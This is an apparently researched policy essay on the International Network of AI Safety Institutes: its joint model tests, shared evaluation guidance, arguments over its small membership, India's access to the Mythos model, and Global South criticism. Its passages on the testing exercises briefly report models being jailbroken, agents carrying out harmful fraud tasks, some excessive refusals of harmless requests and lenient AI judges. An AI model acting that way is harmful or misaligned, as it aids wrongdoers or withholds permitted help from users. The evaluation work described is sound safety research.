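The pilot tested academic knowledge, performance in different languages, and whether the model made things up when it should have kept to a given text. According to NIST, the main lesson was that small differences in method can change the results. The members therefore agreed on their prompting methods at the start of the cybersecurity half of the next exercise, and all used Inspect. In its summary of that exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) said this sped up the review.

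In the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Vij and colleagues report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they did worse in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

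Britain led the cybersecurity half. Its institute ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks from a public benchmark, Cybench, and each of 13,000 prompts from a French one. Japan and South Korea supplied translations to test whether a model's hacking ability depends on the language of the request. In their February summary, the members published what they learned about method from this work, but no scores.

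The third exercise tested agents rather than conversation, and the results were considerably worse. Seah and colleagues describe 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of them on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. A model failed if it carried out any part of a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so the failures include some excessive caution. The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the language, and tended to be too lenient.

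An outside government can read these reports and repeat much of the work. Vij and colleagues put the second exercise's test questions online with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, and Inspect is open-source too. But both full reports anonymise the results. The members who ran the tests presumably know which model is which, but a Nigerian regulator could learn from the third exercise only that one model was about twice as safe as the other, not which one a Nigerian bank should avoid.

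### Testing other countries' languages

The members used reviewers from their own institutes for Farsi, Telugu, Hindi and Cantonese, which are spoken mainly in countries outside the Network. No Indian, Iranian or Chinese government body took part.

Canada's work on Cantonese shows what a country can lose when another tests its language. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but, as Vij and colleagues explain, judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. An institute in Hong Kong would have applied different law. Using the Canadian standard made some questions useless. For example, a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright, because T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The team recommended considering local context when choosing questions for the next exercise.

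The work was still useful to people who speak these languages. When asked in Telugu about a Japanese man's family, one model switched to English and gave details about the actress Reese Witherspoon. In the third exercise, the automatic judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Anyone in India who uses one AI model to grade another can use that finding without belonging to the Network.

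The second and third exercises did not include Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Bengali, although each has more than 200 million speakers. Membership explains only part of this, since Spanish and Portuguese are official languages of the EU, which is a member. But a Brazilian or Bangladeshi institute would have had a strong reason to propose Portuguese or Bengali.

### A say in common practice

The members' February 2026 document on automated evaluations lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The points are fairly general. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The open questions include how much to publish when a method could also help someone misuse a model.

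The document came out of the San Diego meeting in December 2025, where the members talked to researchers and industry. The American institute seems to have had the most influence. NIST wrote that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including a draft on automated benchmarks, and that the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. NIST may have exaggerated because it was promoting its own institute, but the members' longer guidance of July 2026 also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, as NAAIMES (2026) acknowledges.

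The July guidance covers the steps of a test in order, from choosing a benchmark to keeping logs and fixing common bugs. It emphasises "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a careless tester may conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed a better prompt. The members developed the document from their own work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that Australia contributed through its new institute.

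Some members also took up February's open questions in separate articles. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just the model inside them, and France wrote about what to do first when money, time and computing power are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the safety unit of the EU's AI Office as another author in the series. The French advice may be the most useful to a new institute in a poorer country. It recommends deciding which decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. France published this advice, so non-members can follow it too.

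Non-members can use the guidance more easily than they can comment on it. UK AISI mentions industry leaders and civil society organisations at the Seoul meeting in July, but does not mention a public consultation on the text. NIST did invite public comment on its draft about benchmarks, so a Brazilian or Indian institute could have tried to influence the Network by commenting on that draft. Members could argue for changes directly, and some AI companies attended the meeting. This leaves non-member governments in an odd position, because their own evaluators may end up following the guidance.

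None of this guidance is binding, but it could still matter because Adan and colleagues expected agreement among the members to contribute to formal international standards, and companies would find it easier to satisfy several governments that test in the same way. The members already plan to agree on further practices, especially for agents. A country that joins afterwards will have to accept those practices or try to renegotiate them.

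### Training and contacts

Members learn a lot about running evaluations by taking part in them. In the second exercise, Singapore wrote detailed guides for the reviewers, who then argued over borderline answers and added a category for responses they could not sensibly grade. A small team that has done this once should find its next evaluation much easier. Non-members can read about the procedure, but they don't get the practice or have colleagues to ask when something goes wrong.

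The Network doesn't seem to offer much money for training. At the San Francisco meeting, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but the pledges came from individual governments, charities and an industry-backed fund. The largest contribution aimed at poorer countries was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, for the countries it worked with, whether or not they were members. The Trump administration closed USAID the following year, so it is doubtful that all of that money arrived.

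Non-members can also make contacts. Scientists from outside governments attended the first meeting, and a German research institute later planned joint work with Japan's AISI while Germany had no seat of its own. Membership is still more dependable than waiting for invitations, especially for a country whose officials don't already know anyone at the other institutes.

### India's request for Mythos

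India's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 is a useful test of what membership provides, because India was outside the Network and many governments wanted the model. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which can help defenders fix them but can also help attackers exploit them. Anthropic therefore restricted it to selected organisations, in part through Project Glasswing, a programme it launched in April 2026.

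A few Indian organisations got access to Anthropic's Mythos model before their government did. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a small, undisclosed group would use a preview version to look for flaws. Then, in mid-June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Aishwarya Lakshmi T's *Explained* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reported that Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks.

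The order reportedly covered foreign nationals in general, with no exception for the other nine members of the Network. The US government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Prokerala's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The US government had its own access. A US official cited in Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) said the model had found weaknesses in classified systems.

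The shutdown worried Indian officials, who did not want to depend on a tool that another government could switch off. They said Washington had promised continued access to AI (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). Krishnan, the senior IT ministry official, told reporters that "we can't have abrupt cut-offs" (ANI, 2026, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*).

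On 3 July Krishnan confirmed that India was talking to the Americans about joining Project Glasswing to test its critical systems against Anthropic's model. He said existing models could do 60% to 70% of the work in the meantime (IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)). Ten days later he said a formal process was under negotiation with the US government and the developers, and called American export restrictions a hurdle. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had meanwhile set up a "war room" to practise with substitute models.

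In early November, four months after Krishnan's first July statement, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained the access to Mythos that India wanted and would start with slow, limited experiments (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic has not published details of the arrangement, so it is unclear what settled the matter. India was still not a member of the Network, and none of these accounts describes the Network as having a role in the talks.

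India therefore did not need a seat to get access to one of the most restricted models in the world. It had to persuade the American government and the company, which is also how the British institute gets access. A member might have had an easier time, because officials who already test models together may trust each other more. A good test would be whether Kenya, which has a seat but much less influence in Washington, could get the same model as quickly.

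CERT-In also received Mythos for a different purpose than an AISI would, to find flaws in Indian software rather than to check the model for dangers before its release. Few developing countries could repeat what India did. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru and counted 5.8% of its customers in India in 2025, and the United States wanted India's cooperation on technology. Rwanda would have much less to bargain with, so the contacts that come with membership might be more useful to it than to India.

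## The arguments for a small membership

No member government seems to have publicly explained why any developing country is outside the Network. The arguments for a small membership come mostly from think tanks and researchers, who were usually advising the members before their first meeting. Their reasons may be good, but there is little evidence that the members acted on them.

### What officials have said

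The U.S. Department of Commerce named the ten members in September 2024 without giving a reason for leaving other countries out. It gave no reason in its fact sheet that November, and the UK government gave none when it announced the Network's new name in December 2025.

The most useful statements come from two interviews that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave in the summer of 2024. On 31 July, in a conversation published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly said she wanted the Network to be "decentralized, nimble" and to allow deep technical conversation between "trusted allies and partners". This shows an official preference for speed and trust, but Kelly was describing how the Network should work, not explaining why it had turned anyone down.

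Twelve days later an interviewer asked Kelly about China. According to the transcript from the Washington AI Network (2024), which hosts discussions of AI policy, Kelly replied that the Americans were "focused on working with countries that have safety institutes". This seems to be the closest any official has come to explaining why a particular country is absent, and the explanation concerns capacity. But it was a brief answer to an awkward question, and Kelly went straight on to praise a recent meeting with China in Geneva.

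Commerce Secretary Raimondo was less specific, giving no reason for China's absence in an Associated Press interview carried in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. She was still working out which other scientists might come, and thought that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism. Schumer's warning about the Chinese Communist Party, which TIME reported, was much blunter, but he led the Senate, not the departments that organised the Network.

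Officials have not given even a vague explanation for the absence of India, Brazil, Indonesia and other developing countries. Kelly told the Washington AI Network audience that it was very important to have voices from developing countries "part of the network or at the convening". Because she said "or", the Americans could have met that aim just by inviting a few guests to San Francisco.

### The capacity argument

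CSIS made the most careful case for an entry requirement, in a paper that Microsoft funded. It wanted the Network to be open to more countries, partly because a wider membership would help build international agreement, but only if they first showed a minimum level of expertise. The steps of its argument are below, each beside the main objection to it.

1. *The Network exists to speed up the science of AI safety.* This was the main purpose in the Seoul Statement, but it was not the only one the members adopted. In their Mission Statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also hoped to increase the capacity of "a diverse range of actors" to take part in the science.

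2. *A government needs technical expertise to contribute to that science.* CSIS thought that even countries with similar values might not have enough. But running models is only part of the work, as Kenya's grading and fraud tasks showed. CSIS also expected developing countries to notice risks that the members and their companies had missed, which is a contribution too. Before the Bletchley summit, Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, had argued that these countries already had useful experts, some of whom gained their experience by collecting and labelling data for AI systems.

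3. *A member that cannot contribute makes cooperation more expensive and less effective.* Meetings and joint projects take up staff time, and most of the institutes are small. But the cost depends on what the members expect of each other. CSIS itself suggested that the mature institutes should take on more of the work, and that a member's influence should depend on how much it contributed. On those terms, a small institute would cost the others fairly little. Kelly also expected the Network to "help boost capacity in a lot of the member countries", so the Americans were prepared to admit some governments that needed help.

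4. *A country should therefore show that it can contribute before it joins.*

This argument supports a minimum standard, but not a limit of ten members, or any other number, if more countries meet that standard.

The founding members also fit the argument for a small membership rather poorly. When CSIS wrote its paper, Australia and Kenya had no institute, and the Japanese, Singaporean, South Korean and EU bodies were still hiring and setting priorities. Kenya's inclusion is harder to explain than Australia's, but the Americans may have overestimated what Kenya had. At the CSIS event, Kelly listed Kenya among the countries where safety institutes were appearing, which surprised the interviewer, who had not heard of a Kenyan one.

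The argument holds if expertise outside a formal institute counts. It then justifies refusing full membership to governments that have no technical staff to send, and there are probably many of them. It does not justify leaving out India since 2025, or Germany once its new institute is working, unless the members now apply a much higher standard than the one Kenya met.

### The speed argument

Kelly's word "nimble" sums up the case for a group small enough to agree quickly. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, gave a fuller version by comparing three groups that could write safety standards for advanced AI:

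| Group | Ability to keep up with AI | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories of the Seoul Statement | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The global AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are Fort's own judgements. The small group differs slightly from the Network, since it includes Germany and Italy and leaves out Kenya, but the trade-off is much the same. A few rich, friendly governments can work quickly and know the subject well, but other countries may not accept the result.

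1. *AI changes quickly, so advice on testing it soon goes out of date.* Fort notes that ISO and IEC usually revise a standard only every five years, which is a long time in AI. But agreeing quickly has a cost in such a young field. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplicating each other's work so thoroughly that nobody checks the shared methods.

2. *A small group of similar governments agrees faster than a large and varied one.* Adan lists this among the main reasons rich countries prefer exclusive forums, although the same article argues for including more countries. It is plausible, but the Network's own record is not very impressive. According to UK AISI, the members finished their first best-practice document in July 2026, twenty months after their first meeting. In San Diego, members and industry representatives could not agree on how flexible templates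 for test reports should be, as UK AISI reported in February. This is hardly the most divisive question in AI policy.

The global committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers when Fort wrote in 2024, and it had already published 31 AI standards, with 35 more in progress, so a large membership does not prevent a body from producing standards. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Network, because the committee works through established organisations and has mostly dealt with AI in general. Nobody knows how long a Network of thirty members would have taken.

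3. *Each new member would slow the group down.* This is true if every member has to approve every decision. It is much less true if countries opt in to projects, the other arrangement that CSIS thought possible, because a country that stays out of a project cannot hold it up. Adan and colleagues worried that a larger Network might settle for the lowest common denominator, and they proposed working groups as a solution. Each would include the members with the most to offer on its subject. Some groups would be permanent, while others would finish a single project and then disband.

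4. *The members should therefore keep the Network small.*

The argument for a small membership is a reasonable case against giving a hundred governments a vote on everything, but it doesn't help in choosing the ten members. If seats were scarce, it would be odd to give one to France when the EU already had one, and replacing France with India would have kept the group the same size.

Adan mentions the argument that only a few countries build the most advanced AI, so an agreement among them would deal with most of the risk. The Network is not such a group, since it includes Kenya and Australia but leaves out China.

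The other argument is that rules agreed by a small group can spread. Adan's examples are the EU's data protection law, which influenced laws elsewhere, and the plan for a global minimum tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. The tax plan is a good precedent for starting small and then letting others in. The Network also started small, but in July 2026 it still had the same ten members.

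### The trust argument

The United States wanted "trusted allies and partners" as members. Researchers have explained fairly well why trust matters when institutes share what they know, but it is less clear that trust should decide who belongs to the Network.

1. *The Network handles information that could do harm if it leaked.* This is the weakest step, since members get no access to unreleased models through the Network and publish their guidance. Adan and colleagues and Thurnherr both advised keeping the most sensitive material out of the Network, so they did not think that careful selection had made the existing ten safe recipients.

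Members might still show each other some information that they would not publish. In one of the articles that UK AISI summarised in July 2026, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold details such as ways round a model's safeguards and test data on biological or nuclear hazards.

2. *Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.* Thurnherr is convincing on this. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers need ways of drawing that ability out, and a criminal could use the same methods. Test results can also show a rival which lines of research are worth pursuing. If an institute passes on a company's secrets, the company may stop cooperating with it.

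But members can share some information with only part of the network. Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes might share methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already shared intelligence and had suitable security. That rule would probably exclude some of the current ten members from such sharing, and the network could apply it just as easily with twenty members.

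3. *Governments outside the Network are rivals of its members or have weak security.* China is certainly a rival of the United States. Adan and colleagues call it the clearest case and name no other developing country as a rival. They also mention weaker cybersecurity as a possible problem with new members, but they do not compare any outsider's security with that of a member such as Kenya. Without such a comparison, it is hard to argue that Chile or Rwanda would be a greater risk than the governments already inside.

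4. *The members should therefore admit only governments they trust.*

The best argument for strict admission to a network that shares so little sensitive material is probably that people speak more openly among colleagues they know. An institute may be willing to describe a failed test to nine others but not to a rival government. Careful selection might also help in the future. Thurnherr thought that trust built in a practical forum like this one could make closer cooperation possible later, if governments came to need it.

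Both points are reasonable, but members can talk privately without a closed membership. For the San Francisco meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce planned to invite outside experts to "portions of the event", which left the rest for members. A larger Network could also hold closed sessions and limit some to the governments that most trusted each other.

The trust argument therefore justifies restricting some exchanges, and it gives the United States an understandable reason to keep the Chinese government out of them. It barely explains why Brazil and Nigeria are absent.

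### The substitution argument

Some countries may not need a seat because they can get most of the benefits in other ways. In its Mission Statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to engage countries at all levels of development "by sharing information and technical tools". CSIS, Adan and colleagues, and The Future Society also suggested regional institutes and partnerships with other organisations.

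1. *Countries outside the Network mainly need good testing methods and some way to be heard.* They might also want other governments to accept their results. In *Safer together*, The Future Society suggested that members could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in every country. There is no public sign that they have adopted this idea. If they did, a Brazilian institute could follow the Network's guidance perfectly and still find that its tests did not count.

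2. *They can get these things without a seat.* This is largely true of methods, because the members have published them. It is much less true of being heard, since most of the proposed alternatives do not exist yet.

3. *Admitting them would therefore bring them little and cost the members something.* The cost has to come from one of the other arguments, such as slower decisions or a greater risk of leaks. Without it, the fact that a country could manage without a seat is no reason to refuse it one. Australia could have managed with the published guidance too.

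4. *A small Network therefore does little harm to the countries outside it.*

The alternatives have come about to very different degrees:

| Alternative to a seat | Who proposed it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance and tools | The members, in the Mission Statement | The July 2026 guidance and open-source testing software |
| Regional institutes | *Safer together*; Adan and colleagues | The EU's AI Office, but no other regional body is a member |
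| Partnerships with GPAI, the OECD or the G20 | CSIS | The British accounts of the meetings in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026 do not mention any |

The regional option is attractive to small countries because they would not each have to pay for an institute. In *Safer together*, The Future Society suggested the EU as a model and wanted the Network to work with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

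But the EU also shows the limits of regional representation. France has a seat alongside the EU's, and Germany seems to want one, so even governments with a strong regional body do not always think it is enough. An African or Southeast Asian institute would also need its own seat to represent its region properly. Regional representation is therefore an argument for adding a few regional members to the Network rather than keeping its membership as it is.

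Partnerships would reach only some of the countries left out. In Adan's 2023 membership lists, GPAI included Brazil, India, Mexico and Türkiye, and the OECD included Mexico and Türkiye. Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were in neither, although all four signed both of the wider summit statements. A partnership with the G20 would add Indonesia, but Rwanda would still have to rely on the African Union, which represents the whole continent.

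Depending on other countries' institutes is also risky. The Future Society warned in *Safer together* that institutes could suffer badly from relying on each other in critical areas, because a political change or diplomatic quarrel could end their cooperation. A country could then lose access to advice and unpublished test results, though probably not to software that anyone can download. Non-member countries have less claim to that advice and those results even while cooperation lasts.

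The substitution argument is strongest for a small state with few AI specialists, which might gain more from good tools and a regional institute than from sending someone to every meeting. It is weak for India, which has the people to staff an institute and has already announced one.

### How much exclusion the arguments justify

It is striking that the writers who set out these arguments mostly wanted a larger Network. CSIS thought it should be open to more members, and Adan and colleagues saw "good reasons to broaden" it. They were arguing for standards, limited roles and careful growth, and none of them defended a fixed list of ten. Their arguments also have quite different force for different countries:

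| Country | Best argument for leaving it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China | Trust, because of its rivalry with the United States | The members could limit it to particular projects |
| India | Capacity, since it had no institute in 2024 | It announced one in January 2025 |
| Brazil | Capacity, since it is unclear what body it would send | The members have published no standard by which to judge it |
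| Nigeria and Rwanda | Capacity, since neither had an institute in 2024 | Kenya had none either |

Speed is a poor reason to refuse any one of these countries, because an eleventh member would hardly change how the Network works. It is a better reason if they all want to join, because ten developing countries had signed one or both of the wider summit statements but were not members, and admitting them all at once would double the membership. The members would then need either a fair way to choose among them or a lesser form of membership, such as the associate tier that Adan and colleagues proposed.

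Capacity is the best basis for choosing members, but only if applicants know what the existing members expect. CSIS wanted prospective members to show that they could contribute. Brazil or Rwanda cannot do that until the members tell them how much expertise is enough and who will judge the evidence. An entry test is therefore justified, but the members have not published one that any country could take.

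## How the exclusion was contested

Most public objections to the Network's membership came from researchers and from a diplomat whose country was already a member. None of the ten developing countries that had signed a summit statement but remained outside the Network seems to have complained about it by name. The critics rarely asked the Network to admit more countries, and several cared more about building institutions in Africa and Asia.

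### The session in New Delhi

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, made the bluntest objection at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, during the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), he said that the Global South "has always been excluded from this conversation". He added that he could say this "from a position of strength" because Kenya was the only member of the International Network, by which he clearly meant the only one from the Global South. He called a model that leaves out most of the world "not acceptable" and described the new group as "timely but also late".

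His main complaint was about who decides what to test. He said that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that testers give to models, "are not neutral". He did not want a few institutions to decide which harms matter most or when a model counts as safe. He also said that researchers in poorer countries lack computing power and people trained to attack models in search of weaknesses, and that many can only examine a model from the outside. Admitting more countries to the Network would not fix most of this, because the Network gives its members neither computing power nor access to unreleased models.

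Thigo suggested that the new group have regional branches, test data in many languages, a yearly exercise in attacking models, and a Global South report on AI safety. He did not propose that the Network admit more countries. As the envoy of Kenya, a founding member, he was well placed to do so, but there is no public record of Kenya nominating a new member.

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, had opened the session by complaining more broadly, without naming the Network, that organisations, communities and states in the Global South were underrepresented in the world's AI safety bodies. She said many of these states were unlikely to have their own institute soon, and she wanted independent organisations to fill the gap because they work close to where people use AI. If she is right that many states will lack an institute, a network of government institutes would leave out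 much of the world even if it admitted every existing one.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, came closest to asking to join. He recalled that in early conversations the founders had imagined their group as "one node" in the network of safety institutes, where it would represent unheard voices. It is unclear whether anyone proposed this to the members.

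### Objections from Geneva, Delhi and African researchers

Orembo wrote her criticism in July 2026, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. She thinks the institutes neglect everyday harms, which she calls deployment risks. These depend on who uses a system and in what kind of society, so a model can pass every frontier test and still cause them. She also says that countries outside the Network "deny themselves" a chance to shape the safety agenda, which puts at least some of the responsibility on the absent governments.

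She also reported complaints that governments made in Geneva. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places have most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks. These complaints are the closest to official objections from governments outside the Network, but they were about AI governance in general.

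The African researchers led by Segun had complained in 2025 of having little influence over the safety agenda, but they attributed part of the problem to African states themselves. They reported that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Their plan includes an African safety institute, tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi also recommended more representation for the Global South in safety work, along with careful use of scarce money and a role for people outside government in running the new institutes.

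These critics are not entirely independent of each other. Adan, who argued in 2023 for including the Global South and later helped design the three membership tiers, is one of Segun's co-authors. Segun's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, is a founding partner of the group launched in New Delhi. Several publications therefore reflect the views of a fairly small circle, though that doesn't make their arguments any worse.

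Between them, they make three practical claims about what goes wrong when most countries are outside the network. Thigo and Adan also make a moral point, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which would hold even if all three practical claims were false.

### Harms that outsiders cannot see

The first claim is that the Network misses harms that appear only in local languages and institutions. At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells an advice service that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a health facility. Her message translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and a model tested mainly in English could miss the emergency. Orembo cites a similar case from the UN's scientific panel on AI, in which machines translated antibiotics as insecticides.

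The members can reply that they already test models in other languages, and that they found serious failures in Kiswahili because Kenya took part. But Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the New Delhi session that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, so good results in standard Kiswahili may not hold in either city. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and her organisation is working on 50.

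A better reply, based on those numbers, is that adding members would not solve this problem. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said at the launch that the company would want careful local evaluations for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings, repeated as models change. No group of member states could provide evaluations on that scale. If Malawi joined, the Network would gain a few languages but still have no way of testing the rest.

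Deployment risks are even harder to assess this way. An institute can test whether a model gives bad medical advice, but it can't find out in a laboratory whether a lender will let a rejected customer appeal. Institutes founded to study the most advanced models could reasonably leave such questions to national regulators, as long as nobody treats the institutes' test results as proof that a system is safe everywhere.

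The critics are right about the harms, but their evidence is a stronger case for paying for local testing than for enlarging the Network. More members would still help a little, because they might think of different test tasks. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks that every participant used.

### Whether outsiders will adopt the methods

The second claim is that governments without a voice will not adopt what the members agree. Adan argues that as AI gets cheaper to build, abilities that a few countries have today will eventually reach many more, and any agreement will then need those countries too. Sometimes one country's failure can undermine the whole effort. If it does not stop someone publishing software that helps design biological weapons, people everywhere can download it. Adan also expects governments to be more committed to rules they helped to discuss, and warns that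 early agreements can lock in features that later deter other countries.

Adan cites two failed treaties as historical evidence, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment of the 1990s and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Rich countries led both, and Adan says they seem to have faltered because the countries left out did not trust them. But France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Much of the opposition that defeated the treaties therefore came from participants, which weakens the examples.

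The Network's guidance is also much easier to accept than a treaty, because it binds nobody and a government can use the chapters it likes. Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme seemed quite willing to borrow from others at the New Delhi launch. He mentioned the work of the British institute and the OECD, and asked how the rest of the world could get access to such tools and studies. India's government therefore seems unlikely to refuse a testing method just because India had no part in writing it.

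Governments outside the Network also have more international forums to speak in than they did in 2023. Quintin Chou-Lambert, of the UN's office for digital technologies, told the same session that around 30 countries had signed at Seoul and more than 60 in Paris, while over 100 were taking part in New Delhi. The UN dialogue is open to all 193 member states. None of these meetings produces detailed guidance on testing, so they are only a partial substitute for membership.

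It is too early to judge the claim. No government seems to have publicly rejected the Network's guidance, but the first document is only about five months old, and nobody publishes a list of who uses it. The claim will matter more if the members turn their guidance into formal standards that foreign companies and regulators have to meet.

### Whether outsiders will form rival groups

Later events can test the third claim, Adan's 2023 argument that if Western countries kept the Global South out of talks on AI, others could fill the vacuum. Adan named China, which was courting developing countries through its Belt and Road investment programme and had announced an AI study group within BRICS. Two new international bodies followed in 2026: the group that Aneja launched in New Delhi and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai.

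| | Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Launched on 20 February 2026 | Founding agreement signed on 16 July 2026 |
| Who belongs | Research and civil society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America | States: 29 at the signing, 38 by August |
| Main purposes | Study how AI works in real use, develop local ways of overseeing it, and argue for the Global South in international forums | Spread access to AI, build skills, coordinate rules and technical standards, and address risks |
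| Entry rule | None announced at the launch | Open to all states, and the Council decides on applications |

### The group launched in New Delhi

The Global South Network's five founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's centre in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Aneja announced five projects for the network's first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of harms to women, advice for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and tests of how well AI tools serve doctors.

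By its founders' account, the group was formed partly because of exclusion. Aneja presented it as an answer to underrepresentation, and Singh added that existing benchmarks were mostly in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. The group is hardly a rival coalition, since its members are not governments, its founders had thought of joining the institutes' network, and Aneja expected India's safety institute to sit on the steering committee.

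Ravindran was more worried about competition for money. At the summit he had heard about an African network, a Chinese one and a UN one, all concerned with building AI skills or safety, and he wondered how many a funder like the Gates Foundation would want to support. According to JKUAT, a Kenyan university, the UN-supported network began work in Geneva in July with JKUAT as a founding member.

### China's new organisation

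WAICO looks much more like the rival Adan had in mind. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the 29 founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Cuba.

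The organisation's work would overlap only slightly with the Network's. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement covers only civilian AI and that the organisation's tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. The organisation would also coordinate technical standards, and the two groups could eventually clash over this. The agreement contains little about how to test a model.

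Unlike the Network, WAICO has a written entry rule, at least in outline. Magliveras notes that any state may apply and that the Council, in which the members make decisions, approves applications. There are no criteria, so a rejected state would have trouble arguing that it had qualified. The Council can also admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that follows standards policy in China.

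The organisation exists mostly on paper so far. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China became the first country to ratify it only in November. Cao and Sun (2026) reported the ratification for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Magliveras worries about what happens if few other countries ratify, because in an organisation of three members, two would form a quorum.

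### Did exclusion cause it?

China's plans are older than the Network. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) traces them to a 2017 strategy for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and describes WAICO as the part of that plan concerned with global rules. SESEC's account starts with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, a year before the Network first met. According to the Indian magazine India's World, a plan to build AI skills in developing countries came next. Premier Li Qiang then proposed WAICO in July 2025. Exclusion from the Network cannot have caused the first two steps, and China would probably have taken the others anyway.

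Exclusion might still explain why other countries joined. If it did, the governments that had signed up to the AI safety summits and then found themselves outside the Network should have been particularly keen, and Kenya should have had less reason to join. SESEC's list of 37 members, one short of the later total, shows something different:

| Developing countries that had signed a summit statement | In WAICO | Not on SESEC's list |
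|---|---|---|
| Outside the Network | Brazil, China, Indonesia | India, Mexico, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| Inside the Network | Kenya | – |

Apart from China, only two of the nine outsiders joined. Kenya, the only developing country with a seat in the Network, also joined, at the signing ceremony. Its choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that a seat in one group keeps a country out of the other.

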